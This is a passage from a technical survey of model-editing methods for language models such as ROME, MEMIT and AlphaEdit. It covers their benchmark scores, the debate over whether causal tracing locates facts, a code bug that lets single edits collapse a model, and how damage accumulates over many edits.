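|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is low if any of them is low. Every other method either failed to carry the new fact over to rewordings or changed many neighbouring facts. Training MEND on CounterFact itself raised its paraphrase score to 97.0% but lowered its neighbourhood score to 5.5%.

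Even the unedited model scored only 78.1% on neighbouring subjects, so ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points. In GPT-J, it lowered the score by 4.1 points, from 83.0% to 78.9%. Both drops are averages over single edits, and a small average drop can still include a few very harmful edits, including disabling edits, which ruin the model.

The scores also show only which of two answers is more probable, not by how much. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the exact prompt, but by 62.7 points on reworded prompts. The scores fell much less, from 100.0% to 96.4%.

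On an older test, zsRE, ROME left accuracy on unrelated facts unchanged at 24.2%. The other methods barely changed it either, because zsRE picks its unrelated facts at random. A random subject's key will usually overlap very little with the edited one, so by the leakage formula such a test misses damage. CounterFact's neighbours are more likely to reveal leakage.

Edits had mixed results in longer generated text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", while Robert Millikan, another physicist, kept his original field. But when the researchers changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift", meaning that the edit changed what kind of thing the subject was. Fifteen volunteers compared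 texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less likely to find it more fluent.

### Many edits at once with MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time. In GPT-J, it worked well for up to 10 successive edits, but its performance had begun to degrade by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the update across several layers.

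The method replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise. It looks for the matrix that minimises the squared error on the old pairs plus the squared error on all the new ones. If $K_1$ contains the new keys and $R$ contains the differences between the values wanted and the values that the old matrix returns, the change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

$C_0$ is again an estimate of how the old keys are distributed, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old pairs count. This weight affects the edit here but cancels out in ROME. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective, which balances preserving old pairs against memorising new ones.

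With a single new fact, the effect of the compromise is easy to calculate. The share of the intended change that reaches a key $k$ becomes

$$\frac{k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*}$$

In the earlier example with common keys like $k$, the edited key now receives 0.676/1.676, or 40%, of the change, and the common key receives 0.06/1.676, or 3.6%. Both shares have shrunk by the same factor, so for a single edit the softer constraint makes the change smaller but doesn't reduce its effect on the common key relative to its effect on the edited key.

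The use of several layers helps to make up the shortfall. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing suggested:

1. For each fact, find a vector for the stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token, that makes the model give the new answer.
2. Measure the gap between that vector and the current stream, and assign a sixth of it to layer 3.
3. Update layer 3 for all the facts together, using the formula for $\Delta$.
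4. Run the model again, because the edit has changed what later layers read. Measure the remaining gap and assign a fifth of it to layer 4, then a quarter of what remains to layer 5, and so on until layer 8 receives all that is left.

Each layer would contribute a sixth of the total if every layer produced exactly its share of the change. The next measurement includes any shortfall. Spreading the change across layers keeps the alteration to each matrix small, which earlier work had linked to less damage.

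The scores for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J were:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

ROME scored near 50%, which is what guessing between the old and new answers would give. MEND kept its neighbourhood score by leaving the model almost unchanged, and the fine-tuned model no longer generated sensible text. MEMIT's text stayed fluent, but its score on neighbouring subjects fell by about 10 points. With few edits, ROME carried facts over to rewordings better than MEMIT but affected neighbouring subjects slightly more. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact constraint.

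MEMIT's advantage comes partly from solving for all the edits jointly. The formula inverts a matrix that includes the new keys, so the solution balances the edits against one another. Repeated ROME edits use the same $C$, so earlier edits get no special protection. Later methods add other safeguards, such as limiting the size of each change or confining it to directions that existing keys hardly use.

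### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where the model stores facts. When they tried the method at every layer and at different tokens, it worked best at the subject's last token, and edits carried over to rewordings best around layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same region.

That comparison used averages over many facts. The averages would agree just as well if layer 18 were the best place to edit every fact, regardless of its trace. In the GPT-J experiment described earlier, Hase and colleagues compared traces with edit results fact by fact and found almost no relationship. The traces often peaked at layers that editors don't normally use, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the usual edits still worked.

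They then looked for a version of editing that causal tracing might predict better. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and inserting the answer the model gave when its input was noisy. In the variant closest to causal tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. They tested ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers.

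The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success, averaged over all these combinations. Adding a fact's tracing result explained at most a further 3.2%. Tracing results were most closely related to edit success when the model was fine-tuned to answer correctly despite noise, but even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose a layer. The results were similar on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and with a method that located facts by zeroing representations instead of restoring them.

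A ceiling effect could account for some of the original result, because ROME worked almost perfectly at nearly every layer and left little variation for tracing to explain. It is less convincing for the wider experiment, where the choice of layer left about two-fifths of the variation unexplained on average and tracing still accounted for almost none of the remainder.

Given these findings, an editor can't use a trace of a particular fact to choose which layer to change, or conclude from a successful edit that the layer held the fact. The findings are compatible with the key-value description of MLP layers, and they fit the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. Causal tracing may still be right about where a model carries information during a run. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the subject's last token as a good place to intervene, although they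 point out that the evidence for this is also an average.

Tracing may point to different layers for the same fact, depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. This is only one example, but a method that edits a single layer needs a more consistent way to choose that layer.

The relationship between tracing effects and editing success also differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had faded. These correlations compare whole layers, so even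 the one for LLaDA doesn't contradict the fact-by-fact result of Hase and colleagues.

### Why edits work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer could override information from other layers. Makelov and colleagues proposed a more detailed mechanism. An MLP layer has about four times as many neurons as its output has dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the directions in its neuron activity have no effect on the output. Those directions can still distinguish one subject from another, and an intervention can connect them to the output.

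A layer with two neurons is enough to show how. Suppose that the layer's output depends only on the second neuron, which is inactive for both the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The first neuron distinguishes the two buildings, but the layer's output weights ignore it. An experimenter now takes the run for the Eiffel Tower and replaces only the part of the activity that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with its value from the Colosseum run:

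| | First neuron (ignored) | Second neuron (sets the output) |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, diagonal part replaced | 0 | −1 |
| Eiffel Tower, both neurons replaced | −1 | 0 |

Replacing the diagonal part changes the output from 0 to −1, which could push the prediction from "Paris" towards "Rome". Replacing both neurons changes nothing, because the layer's output is the same for both buildings. A rank-one edit can similarly change the prediction by giving the first neuron an output weight. The edit needs a key that identifies the subject and a value that later layers respond to, but the layer doesn't need to have stored the old fact.

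To test this on real edits, Makelov and colleagues looked for changes along a single direction that would reproduce ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL, and found close matches in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of each direction that the original output weights map to zero, the interventions scored below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. ROME normally edits this model at layer 18, just below that range, so the evidence is strongest for the later layers.

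Makelov and colleagues call it an "interpretability illusion" when such an intervention seems to locate a feature. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label and criticise the test behind it. They apply the test to a small network that copies its input, using a direction that both sides regard as genuine. Changing the input's representation from 1 to 5 along that direction makes the network output 5. Removing the ignored part of the direction lowers the output to 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify the direction as an illusion.

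This weakens the low scores as evidence that a layer doesn't store a fact. It weakens the explanation of editing less, because an edit can create a new pathway. Makelov and colleagues say that the mistake in ROME's case would be to infer from a successful edit that the fact was stored where the edit was made, not to make the edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a general behaviour, answering truthfully, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. They first picked the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a simple intervention, changing these heads improved truthfulness far more than changing random ones. But when they optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and about as well as training the attention output weights throughout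 the model. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, 5 matched the full training. So when editing one location seems to work better than editing others, the reason may be that the intervention was poorly chosen for the others.

Localisation may still help if it identifies a mechanism and not just an effect on the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing which weights to train in three Gemma and Llama models. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than updating the whole model. The other method was to choose the MLP layers that add a fact to the subject's representation. For athletes, these were the layers where a simple classifier rapidly got better at identifying the person's sport from the model's internal activity.

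Edits confined to those layers had fewer side effects and held up better when the researchers asked about the facts in a multiple-choice format or tried to retrain the model to give the old answers. Hase and colleagues hadn't tested resistance to retraining, so the two studies are compatible. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the selected layers instead of making rank-one edits, so their results don't show whether ROME would benefit from the same choice of layers.

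## Why a single edit can destroy a model

In 2024, researchers found that a single ROME edit can occasionally ruin a model, even though the method scores well on average. The main cause was a bug in the published code that sometimes made it divide by a number close to zero. This happened mostly when the edited subject was the first token of the prompt, because transformers represent the first token differently from later ones.

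### Disabling edits

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME edits one after another to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact. The models declined slowly, then failed abruptly after between about 100 and about 1,000 edits. One edited GPT-J completed a sentence about a television show mostly by repeating the word "CBS" dozens of times.

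To check whether earlier edits had weakened the models, Gupta and colleagues applied each edit that had triggered one of these failures to an unedited model. Each edit still crippled the model by itself, so they called these disabling edits. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, measured how common these edits are. They made each of CounterFact's 21,919 edits separately, starting from the original model every time, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. They also tested the worst edited version of each model on three standard tasks:

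| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that caused collapse | 77 (0.35%) | 85 (0.39%) | 21 (0.10%) |
| Perplexity, before and after the worst edit | 68 → 179,838 | 50 → 184,391 | 37 → 7,751 |
| Physical common sense (chance: 50%) | 70.8% → 52.7% | 75.4% → 51.9% | 78.5% → 50.9% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (chance: 25%) | 40.0% → 25.7% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 57.1% → 26.1% |
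| Predicting a passage's last word (chance: 0%) | 44.6% → 0% | 61.4% → 0% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

Even a 0.35% rate is a serious problem for anyone making many edits. A random series of 200 edits to GPT-2 XL would have about a 50% chance of including a disabling one, and a series of 1,000 a 97% chance. This is consistent with the range in which Gupta and colleagues saw their models fail.

Largely the same edits broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their subjects were nearly always single common words at the start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the" or "iPhone, produced by". To test this pattern, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits that followed it, and 469 of them, about a third, collapsed GPT-2 XL. Some of the others may have been harmless because their subjects, though single words, consisted of several tokens.

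### Two keys in one formula

ROME's derivation uses the same key throughout, $k_*$, which is averaged over random texts placed before the subject. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published code sometimes used a second key instead, $k_u$, which comes from the prompt without any added text:

$$\Delta_{\text{derived}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*} \qquad\quad \Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_u}$$

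The left denominator is the squared length of one key after whitening, so it is positive for any nonzero key. The right denominator is the dot product of two different keys after whitening, which is close to zero when the whitened keys are nearly perpendicular, however long they are.

The code's version still makes the layer return exactly $v_*$ for $k_u$, so a test with the original prompt finds that the edit worked. The damage is to other keys. A key $k$ receives the change $v_* - Wk_u$ multiplied by

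$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_u}$$

For a small example, let $C$ be the identity matrix and $k_*$ be $(1, 0)$. The table compares a normal case, in which the two keys are similar, with one in which they are almost perpendicular:

| Share of the change received by | $k_u = (0.9, 0.4)$ | $k_u = (0.01, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| The subject with no text before it, $k_u$ | 100% | 100% |
| The subject with text before it, $k_*$ | 111% | 10,000% |
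| An unrelated subject, (0.2, 0.98) | 22% | 2,000% |

Every token in a text has a key at the edited layer. When the denominator is tiny, the edit overwhelms the layer's normal output for any token whose key overlaps even slightly with $k_*$.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mistake and measured both parts of the fraction. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 in normal cases and 0.04 in collapse cases, while the numerator only doubled, from 80 to 169. From these averages, the update in a collapse case would be about 500 times the normal size, close to the difference Gupta and colleagues had measured in the weights. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 in normal cases and 0.04 in collapse cases.

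GPT-2 XL's perplexity was 69 before editing. None of 1,000 normal edits raised it above 74, but in the collapse cases it rose to as much as 26,085. An appendix to the same study gives the maximum for the collapse cases as 179,186, which is close to the figure in the group's earlier paper, but a model with either perplexity is useless.

### Why the first token is different

The code used the wrong key in every edit, but this usually did little harm because $k_u$ and $k_*$ were similar. They differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because $k_u$ is then the key of a first token, while $k_*$ comes from prompts in which other text precedes the subject.

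Yang and colleagues found that first tokens in GPT-2 XL have unusual keys even in prompts that don't lead to collapse. When they put random text before the subjects of collapse cases, the subjects' keys looked normal. First-token keys are also very similar to each other. At the edited layer, their average distance from their common centre was 0.58, compared with 13.9 for the keys of later tokens. The key of "Germany" at the start of a prompt therefore differs little from the key of "France" or "iPhone" in the same position.

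*KnowledgeDebugger* illustrates the two conditions with three new edits to GPT-2 XL. An edit to "Sri Lanka" at the start of a prompt was harmless because the name has more than one token. An edit to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt was also harmless. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with the single token "China" at the start of the prompt, increased perplexity 50-fold.

One likely reason for the difference is that these models process text from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself. Yang and colleagues found no difference between first tokens and others in the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can also attend to later ones. Position embeddings, which encode each token's position, explain only part of the effect. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding lowered the average perplexity of the collapsed GPT-2 XL models from 19,878 to 1,398, which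 is still a collapse. The same change barely helped in GPT-J.

Research on massive activations, the huge and nearly constant values that super weights produce, suggests how the keys become so similar. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 they occur only at the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that in each of seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first in the input.

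Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to attention. A token that attends only to itself undergoes the same transformation in every prompt, which moves it towards a direction that an early MLP layer amplifies enormously. This produces a few huge values that dominate the vector after normalisation, so it is almost the same whatever the word was. They did not study GPT-2, but their explanation fits its nearly identical first-token keys.

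### Repairing the code

The obvious repair is to use one key throughout. Gupta and colleagues tried both options, calling the version with the averaged key r-ROME and the version with the unprefixed key p-ROME. They tested them in GPT-J on 5,000 CounterFact edits, first separately and then in succession:

| | Published code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, separate edits | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
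| Overall score, edits in succession | 57.5 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
| Efficacy, edits in succession | 62.4% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

With the repaired code, r-ROME, the largest weight changes shrank by orders of magnitude and the sudden collapses disappeared, but the model still got gradually worse as edits accumulated. In GPT-2 XL, where the fault affects few edits, the repair did not improve the overall score for separate edits, which was 89.4 with the published code and 89.2 with r-ROME.

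Yang and colleagues made the same change as r-ROME, under the name C-ROME, and tested it on the collapse cases alone:

| Collapse cases only | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity, published code | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Highest perplexity, C-ROME | 71 | 52 | 33 |
| Efficacy, C-ROME | 5.2% | 30.6% | 18.7% |
| Efficacy, C-ROME with text added before the test prompt | 100% | 100% | 91.3% |

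C-ROME prevented the collapses but usually failed to change the answer. In GPT-2 XL, it succeeded in only 4 of the 77 cases (5.2% efficacy). The edit was stored under the averaged key, but the test prompt began with the subject and so produced the first-token key. Only about 0.4% of the change (0.04/9.60) would reach that key, by the formula for how much of an edit reaches other keys, with 9.60 as a typical denominator.

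Adding random text before the test prompt gave the subject a normal key, and the edits then worked. However, they still carried over poorly to reworded prompts. In GPT-2 XL, they worked on reworded prompts in 17% of collapse cases, compared with 42% of normal cases.

### The error and the method

The collapse caused by disabling edits comes from a fault in ROME's implementation, since using one key consistently removes it without changing the layer, the target value or the derivation. Gupta and colleagues reach this conclusion in *Rebuilding ROME*, though they had called disabling edits a fundamental limitation of ROME when they first described them.

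C-ROME fails to write the fact because of a limitation of the method. ROME stores an edit under one key per subject, but "Germany" has very different keys at the start of a text and later on. Averaging over more random texts wouldn't help, because the subject isn't the first token in any of them. r-ROME should have the same weakness, since it makes the same change to the code.

p-ROME avoids that problem but may create another. It would store an edit to "Germany" under a key that almost every first token shares, so the edit could also affect prompts that begin with "France". The published scores can't settle this, because they don't report the first-token cases separately.

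Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, saw the same sudden jumps in weight size but attributed them to ROME's practice of editing a fixed layer. In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing suggested that the model retrieved the affected facts in its first five layers, well before the layer that ROME edits. They recommend choosing the layer separately for each fact.

The mismatch between keys can explain much of this evidence. First-token keys in GPT-2 XL become tightly clustered only after layer 8, so an edit in an earlier layer would largely avoid the problem. The repaired code also prevents collapse at the usual layer, which would be hard to explain if the layer itself were the cause. But two of the eleven GPT-2 XL examples that Hu and colleagues list don't fit the first-token pattern. One concerns the official language of Kalajoki, a Finnish town whose name comes at the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues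 selected their examples partly by hand and used different criteria from Yang and colleagues, so these two may be a different kind of failure.

### The Llama 2 cases

Llama 2 normally adds a special token at the start of every text, so a subject is never the first token. The edits that break GPT-2 XL and GPT-J don't break Llama 2 unless researchers remove that token. The 21 edits that do break it involve names ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." and "Bandai Co., Ltd." These edits harmed none of the other four models that Yang and colleagues tested.

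The collapse again came from a small denominator, which averaged 0.01 in these cases and 2.63 in normal ones. Using one key instead of two prevented it. Yang and colleagues did not establish why the two keys differ, and chose not to pursue the question because the problem is so rare.

Massive activations are a plausible explanation. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B has them at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the full stop keeps its massive activation even when the special starting token is present. The full stop in "Jr." would therefore have one when the prompt begins with the name. To compute the averaged key, random texts are placed before the name, and judging by the examples in *Rebuilding ROME*, these texts seem to end in full stops. The full stop in "Jr." would then no longer be the first, so it would have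 an ordinary key.

The order of the layers also fits this explanation, since massive activations appear in Llama 2 7B at layer 2 and ROME edits the model at layer 5. An easy test would be to compute the averaged key from random texts without full stops or line breaks. If the explanation is right, the two keys should then be similar, and the published code should no longer cause a collapse.

### Newer models and other editors

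Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have the same weakness as Llama 2 when researchers remove the starting token. With the token in place, both models survived the edits that had broken the older models. Yang and colleagues tested them only on those edits, so both models could have rare triggers of their own, as Llama 2 does.

There is little evidence from more recent models. The successful edit to Llama 3.1 8B in *KnowledgeDebugger* had its subject near the end of the prompt, where theory predicts no collapse. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect results for single edits and includes tests of Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-14B. But those tests use zsRE, on which Yang and colleagues found no collapses even with GPT-J and the faulty code. The prompts in zsRE are questions, such as who designed a villa, so the subject rarely comes first.

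MEMIT appears to be safe from this kind of collapse. One fact broke GPT-J when it came after a long series of MEMIT edits, but it did no harm when Gupta and colleagues inserted it first. They suggest that MEMIT is more stable because it spreads each edit over several layers. Another reason is that, for a single edit, MEMIT divides by $1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$, which can't be less than 1.

A single edit with Knowledge Neurons can also collapse a model. When Yang and colleagues used the method to make 1,000 separate CounterFact edits in each of their three models, many of the edited models collapsed. Knowledge Neurons doesn't use ROME's formula, so the mismatch between keys can't explain these collapses.

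## How damage builds up over many edits

Repairing ROME's code stops single edits from ruining a model, but a long series of ordinary edits can still ruin it. Each edit slightly changes the layer's output for keys it wasn't meant to affect, and these changes add up. Edits also tend to increase the norm of the weight matrix, which makes the editor write larger values, which increase the norm further. Newer methods slow or stop this growth. The best have made tens or hundreds of thousands of edits without the model collapsing, although results depend heavily on the test.

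### Small changes that add up

By the leakage formula, every rank-one edit passes a share of its change on to other keys. If $d_i$ is the change that edit $i$ is meant to make and $s_i$ is the share that reaches some other key, then after $n$ edits the layer's output for that key has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i d_i$$

Suppose each of 400 edits moves the output by 0.01. If the directions are unrelated, many of the movements cancel, and the total is about 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. If the directions are all the same, the total is 0.01 × 400 = 4.

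Real edits seem to change a model's weights more than unrelated edits would, but less than identical ones. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, made successive ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and added up the absolute changes to the weights. The total was 7.0 times as large after 15 edits as after one. Fifteen identical edits would have made it 15 times as large, and 15 unrelated edits of equal size would have made it roughly four or five times as large.

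Each edit after the first also starts from a model that has already changed. ROME finds each value by gradient descent in the current model, so it fits the value for the 500th edit to a model that contains the previous 499, whereas it fitted the value for the first edit to the unedited model.

ROME edits a single layer, and its edits don't change the keys there because the keys are computed before the edited matrix. MEMIT edits several layers, so changing the first alters the keys in the others. After MEMIT stores a fact in layer 8 under one key, later edits may cause the same subject to produce a slightly different key there.

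### Why the weights keep growing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, worked out how one edit changes the size of the matrix. Let $\lVert W\rVert^2$ be the sum of the squared weights. In the simple case where keys are equally common in all directions, a rank-one edit gives

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

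The edit replaces the value the matrix returns for $k$ and leaves its output for every perpendicular direction unchanged. If $k$ has length 1, the sum of the matrix's squared entries therefore changes by the squared length of the new value minus that of the old one. For example, replacing a value of length 1 with one of length 2 raises the sum by 4 − 1 = 3. A new value shorter than the old one would lower the sum.

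Growth is therefore not inevitable, but Liu and colleagues found that new values are usually longer than old ones. They also found that both get longer as the matrix grows, and that new values do so faster. Let $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ be the rates at which the squared lengths rise with $\lVert W\rVert^2$, and let $K$ be the average of $1/\lVert k\rVert^2$. Leaving out constant terms, each edit multiplies the expected squared norm by

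$$R = 1 + K(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

This is compound growth. If $R$ is 1.01, the squared norm grows 2.7-fold over 100 edits, 145-fold over 500 and about 21,000-fold over 1,000.

The two rates come from fitting lines to measurements, and the derivation doesn't explain why new values grow faster. One plausible reason is that later layers normalise the residual stream before using it, so once earlier edits have enlarged the stream, a correction has to be larger to have the same effect.

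### The experiments of 2024

In the experiments that revealed disabling edits, Gupta and colleagues also tracked the slow decline before each sudden failure. About every ten edits, they tested the model on four language tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases, and checked whether it still gave the answers that earlier edits had inserted. With ROME in GPT-J, almost every new edit worked until the failure, so checking only the latest edit would have given no warning. Meanwhile, the neighbourhood score fell, the model lost more of its earlier edits, and its scores on the four tasks declined.

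When Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to insert facts into GPT-J one at a time, the model lasted about 1,400 edits before it collapsed. It lost about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME, and it kept its general abilities until close to the collapse. GPT-2 XL did worse, losing the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. Since the edit that finally broke GPT-J was harmless when made on its own, the collapse under MEMIT is better evidence of accumulated damage than ROME's sudden failures.

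At about the same time, Gu and colleagues tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL, Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B. They measured eight abilities, including mathematical reasoning, question answering, summarisation and dialogue. With ROME, the scores fluctuated and dropped within as few as 20 edits to GPT-2 XL and 10 to Llama 1. A single edit with Knowledge Neurons reduced all the scores to nearly zero. Inserting more facts at once also tended to do more harm, in tests that used batches of up to 3,000 facts for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL.

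Gu and colleagues blame the damage on overfitting, meaning that fitting the new facts changes the weights too much. After one ROME edit, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. These figures show that the weights changed a lot, but not that overfitting damaged the model's other abilities.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared editors over longer series of CounterFact edits. The table shows its results for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, on which guessing would score 25%. The table also gives the norm of the edited weights, which *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) measured in separate runs on the same model. PMET is an editor similar to MEMIT.

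| Edits | ROME: score | ROME: norm | MEMIT: score | MEMIT: norm | PMET: score | MEND: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 117 | 45.9% | 117 | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 118 | 45.7% | 117 | 45.9% | 45.7% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 143 | 45.7% | 118 | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 269 | 44.3% | 122 | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | – | – | 0% | 6,307 | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0% | 9,291 | 45.7% | 45.7% |

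A score near zero is far below chance, so the model was no longer choosing an option. Its answers to a word problem whose solution is 366 also got worse. After 50 ROME edits, the model wrote a readable but muddled solution and answered 9. After 100, it repeated "4." over and over. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models that Li and colleagues tested produced only empty text or random characters.

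The norms are consistent with runaway growth, but they don't follow a single exponential curve. Under MEMIT, the norm rose by 4% over the first 100 edits, grew 52-fold over the next 400 and then 1.5-fold over the last 500. The norm also does not fully explain the damage, because under ROME the model's performance had already fallen almost to chance when the norm was only 22% above its starting value.

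The table makes PMET and MEND look safer than they are. PMET destroyed Mistral 7B within 20 edits and GPT-2 XL within 50. The MEND scores don't measure whether the edits lasted, and Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-J lost MEND's earlier edits almost immediately.

Li and colleagues also conclude that editing damages larger models less, but their results from editing six Pythia models with ROME and MEMIT give this little support. After ten ROME edits, the model with 2.8 billion weights still scored 22.7% on MMLU, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion scored 1.9% and 2.6%. Before editing, all six scored between 24% and 28%, which is close to guessing. With MEMIT, 100 edits barely affected any of them.

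One study concludes that a few dozen edits make models less safe. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, 50 ROME edits cut the score on a truthfulness test from 39.2% to 26.4%. The MMLU score also fell, from 53.5% to 41.2%, so general damage to the model may account for much of the drop in truthfulness.

### Limiting the size of each update

The simplest remedy is to change less at each step. Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, which compares each weight's change with the weight itself, keeps the largest relative changes (typically the top 40%) and cancels the rest. For example, a change of 0.1 would probably be kept for a weight of 1 but might not be for a weight of 5. Edits kept over 94% of their success on the original and reworded prompts, and the models kept more of their ability to summarise text and answer questions. However, the tests covered only about 20 edits, and sentiment analysis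 still got worse.

Liu and colleagues ran much longer tests, editing one CounterFact fact at a time. They counted a model as collapsed when its overall editing score fell to 60 or lower, on a scale where guessing would give 50. Llama 3 8B collapsed after about 400 edits with both MEMIT and RECT. GPT-J collapsed after 1,600 edits with MEMIT and 2,800 with RECT.

Limiting the size of each edit doesn't limit the total change, because small increases can compound. Stronger limits do work for more edits. ENCORE, for example, stops the search for a new value early and penalises large weight changes. After 10,000 ENCORE edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 92% of the edited facts. On a longer series of real changes to Wikidata, ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000 edits.

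### Writing in unused directions

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts the direction of an update. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, describe how it works. Let the columns of $K_0$ be a large sample of the keys that the model already uses. AlphaEdit decomposes $K_0K_0^\top$ into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the keys use each one. It collects the unused directions as the columns of a matrix $\bar V$ and computes

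$$P = \bar V\bar V^\top$$

Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps only the part that lies in unused directions. Since the stored keys have no such part, $PK_0 = 0$. The editor then adds $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$, which leaves the output for every stored key unchanged:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

To choose $\Delta$, AlphaEdit minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2$$

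where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The last term discourages changes to earlier edits but doesn't forbid them.

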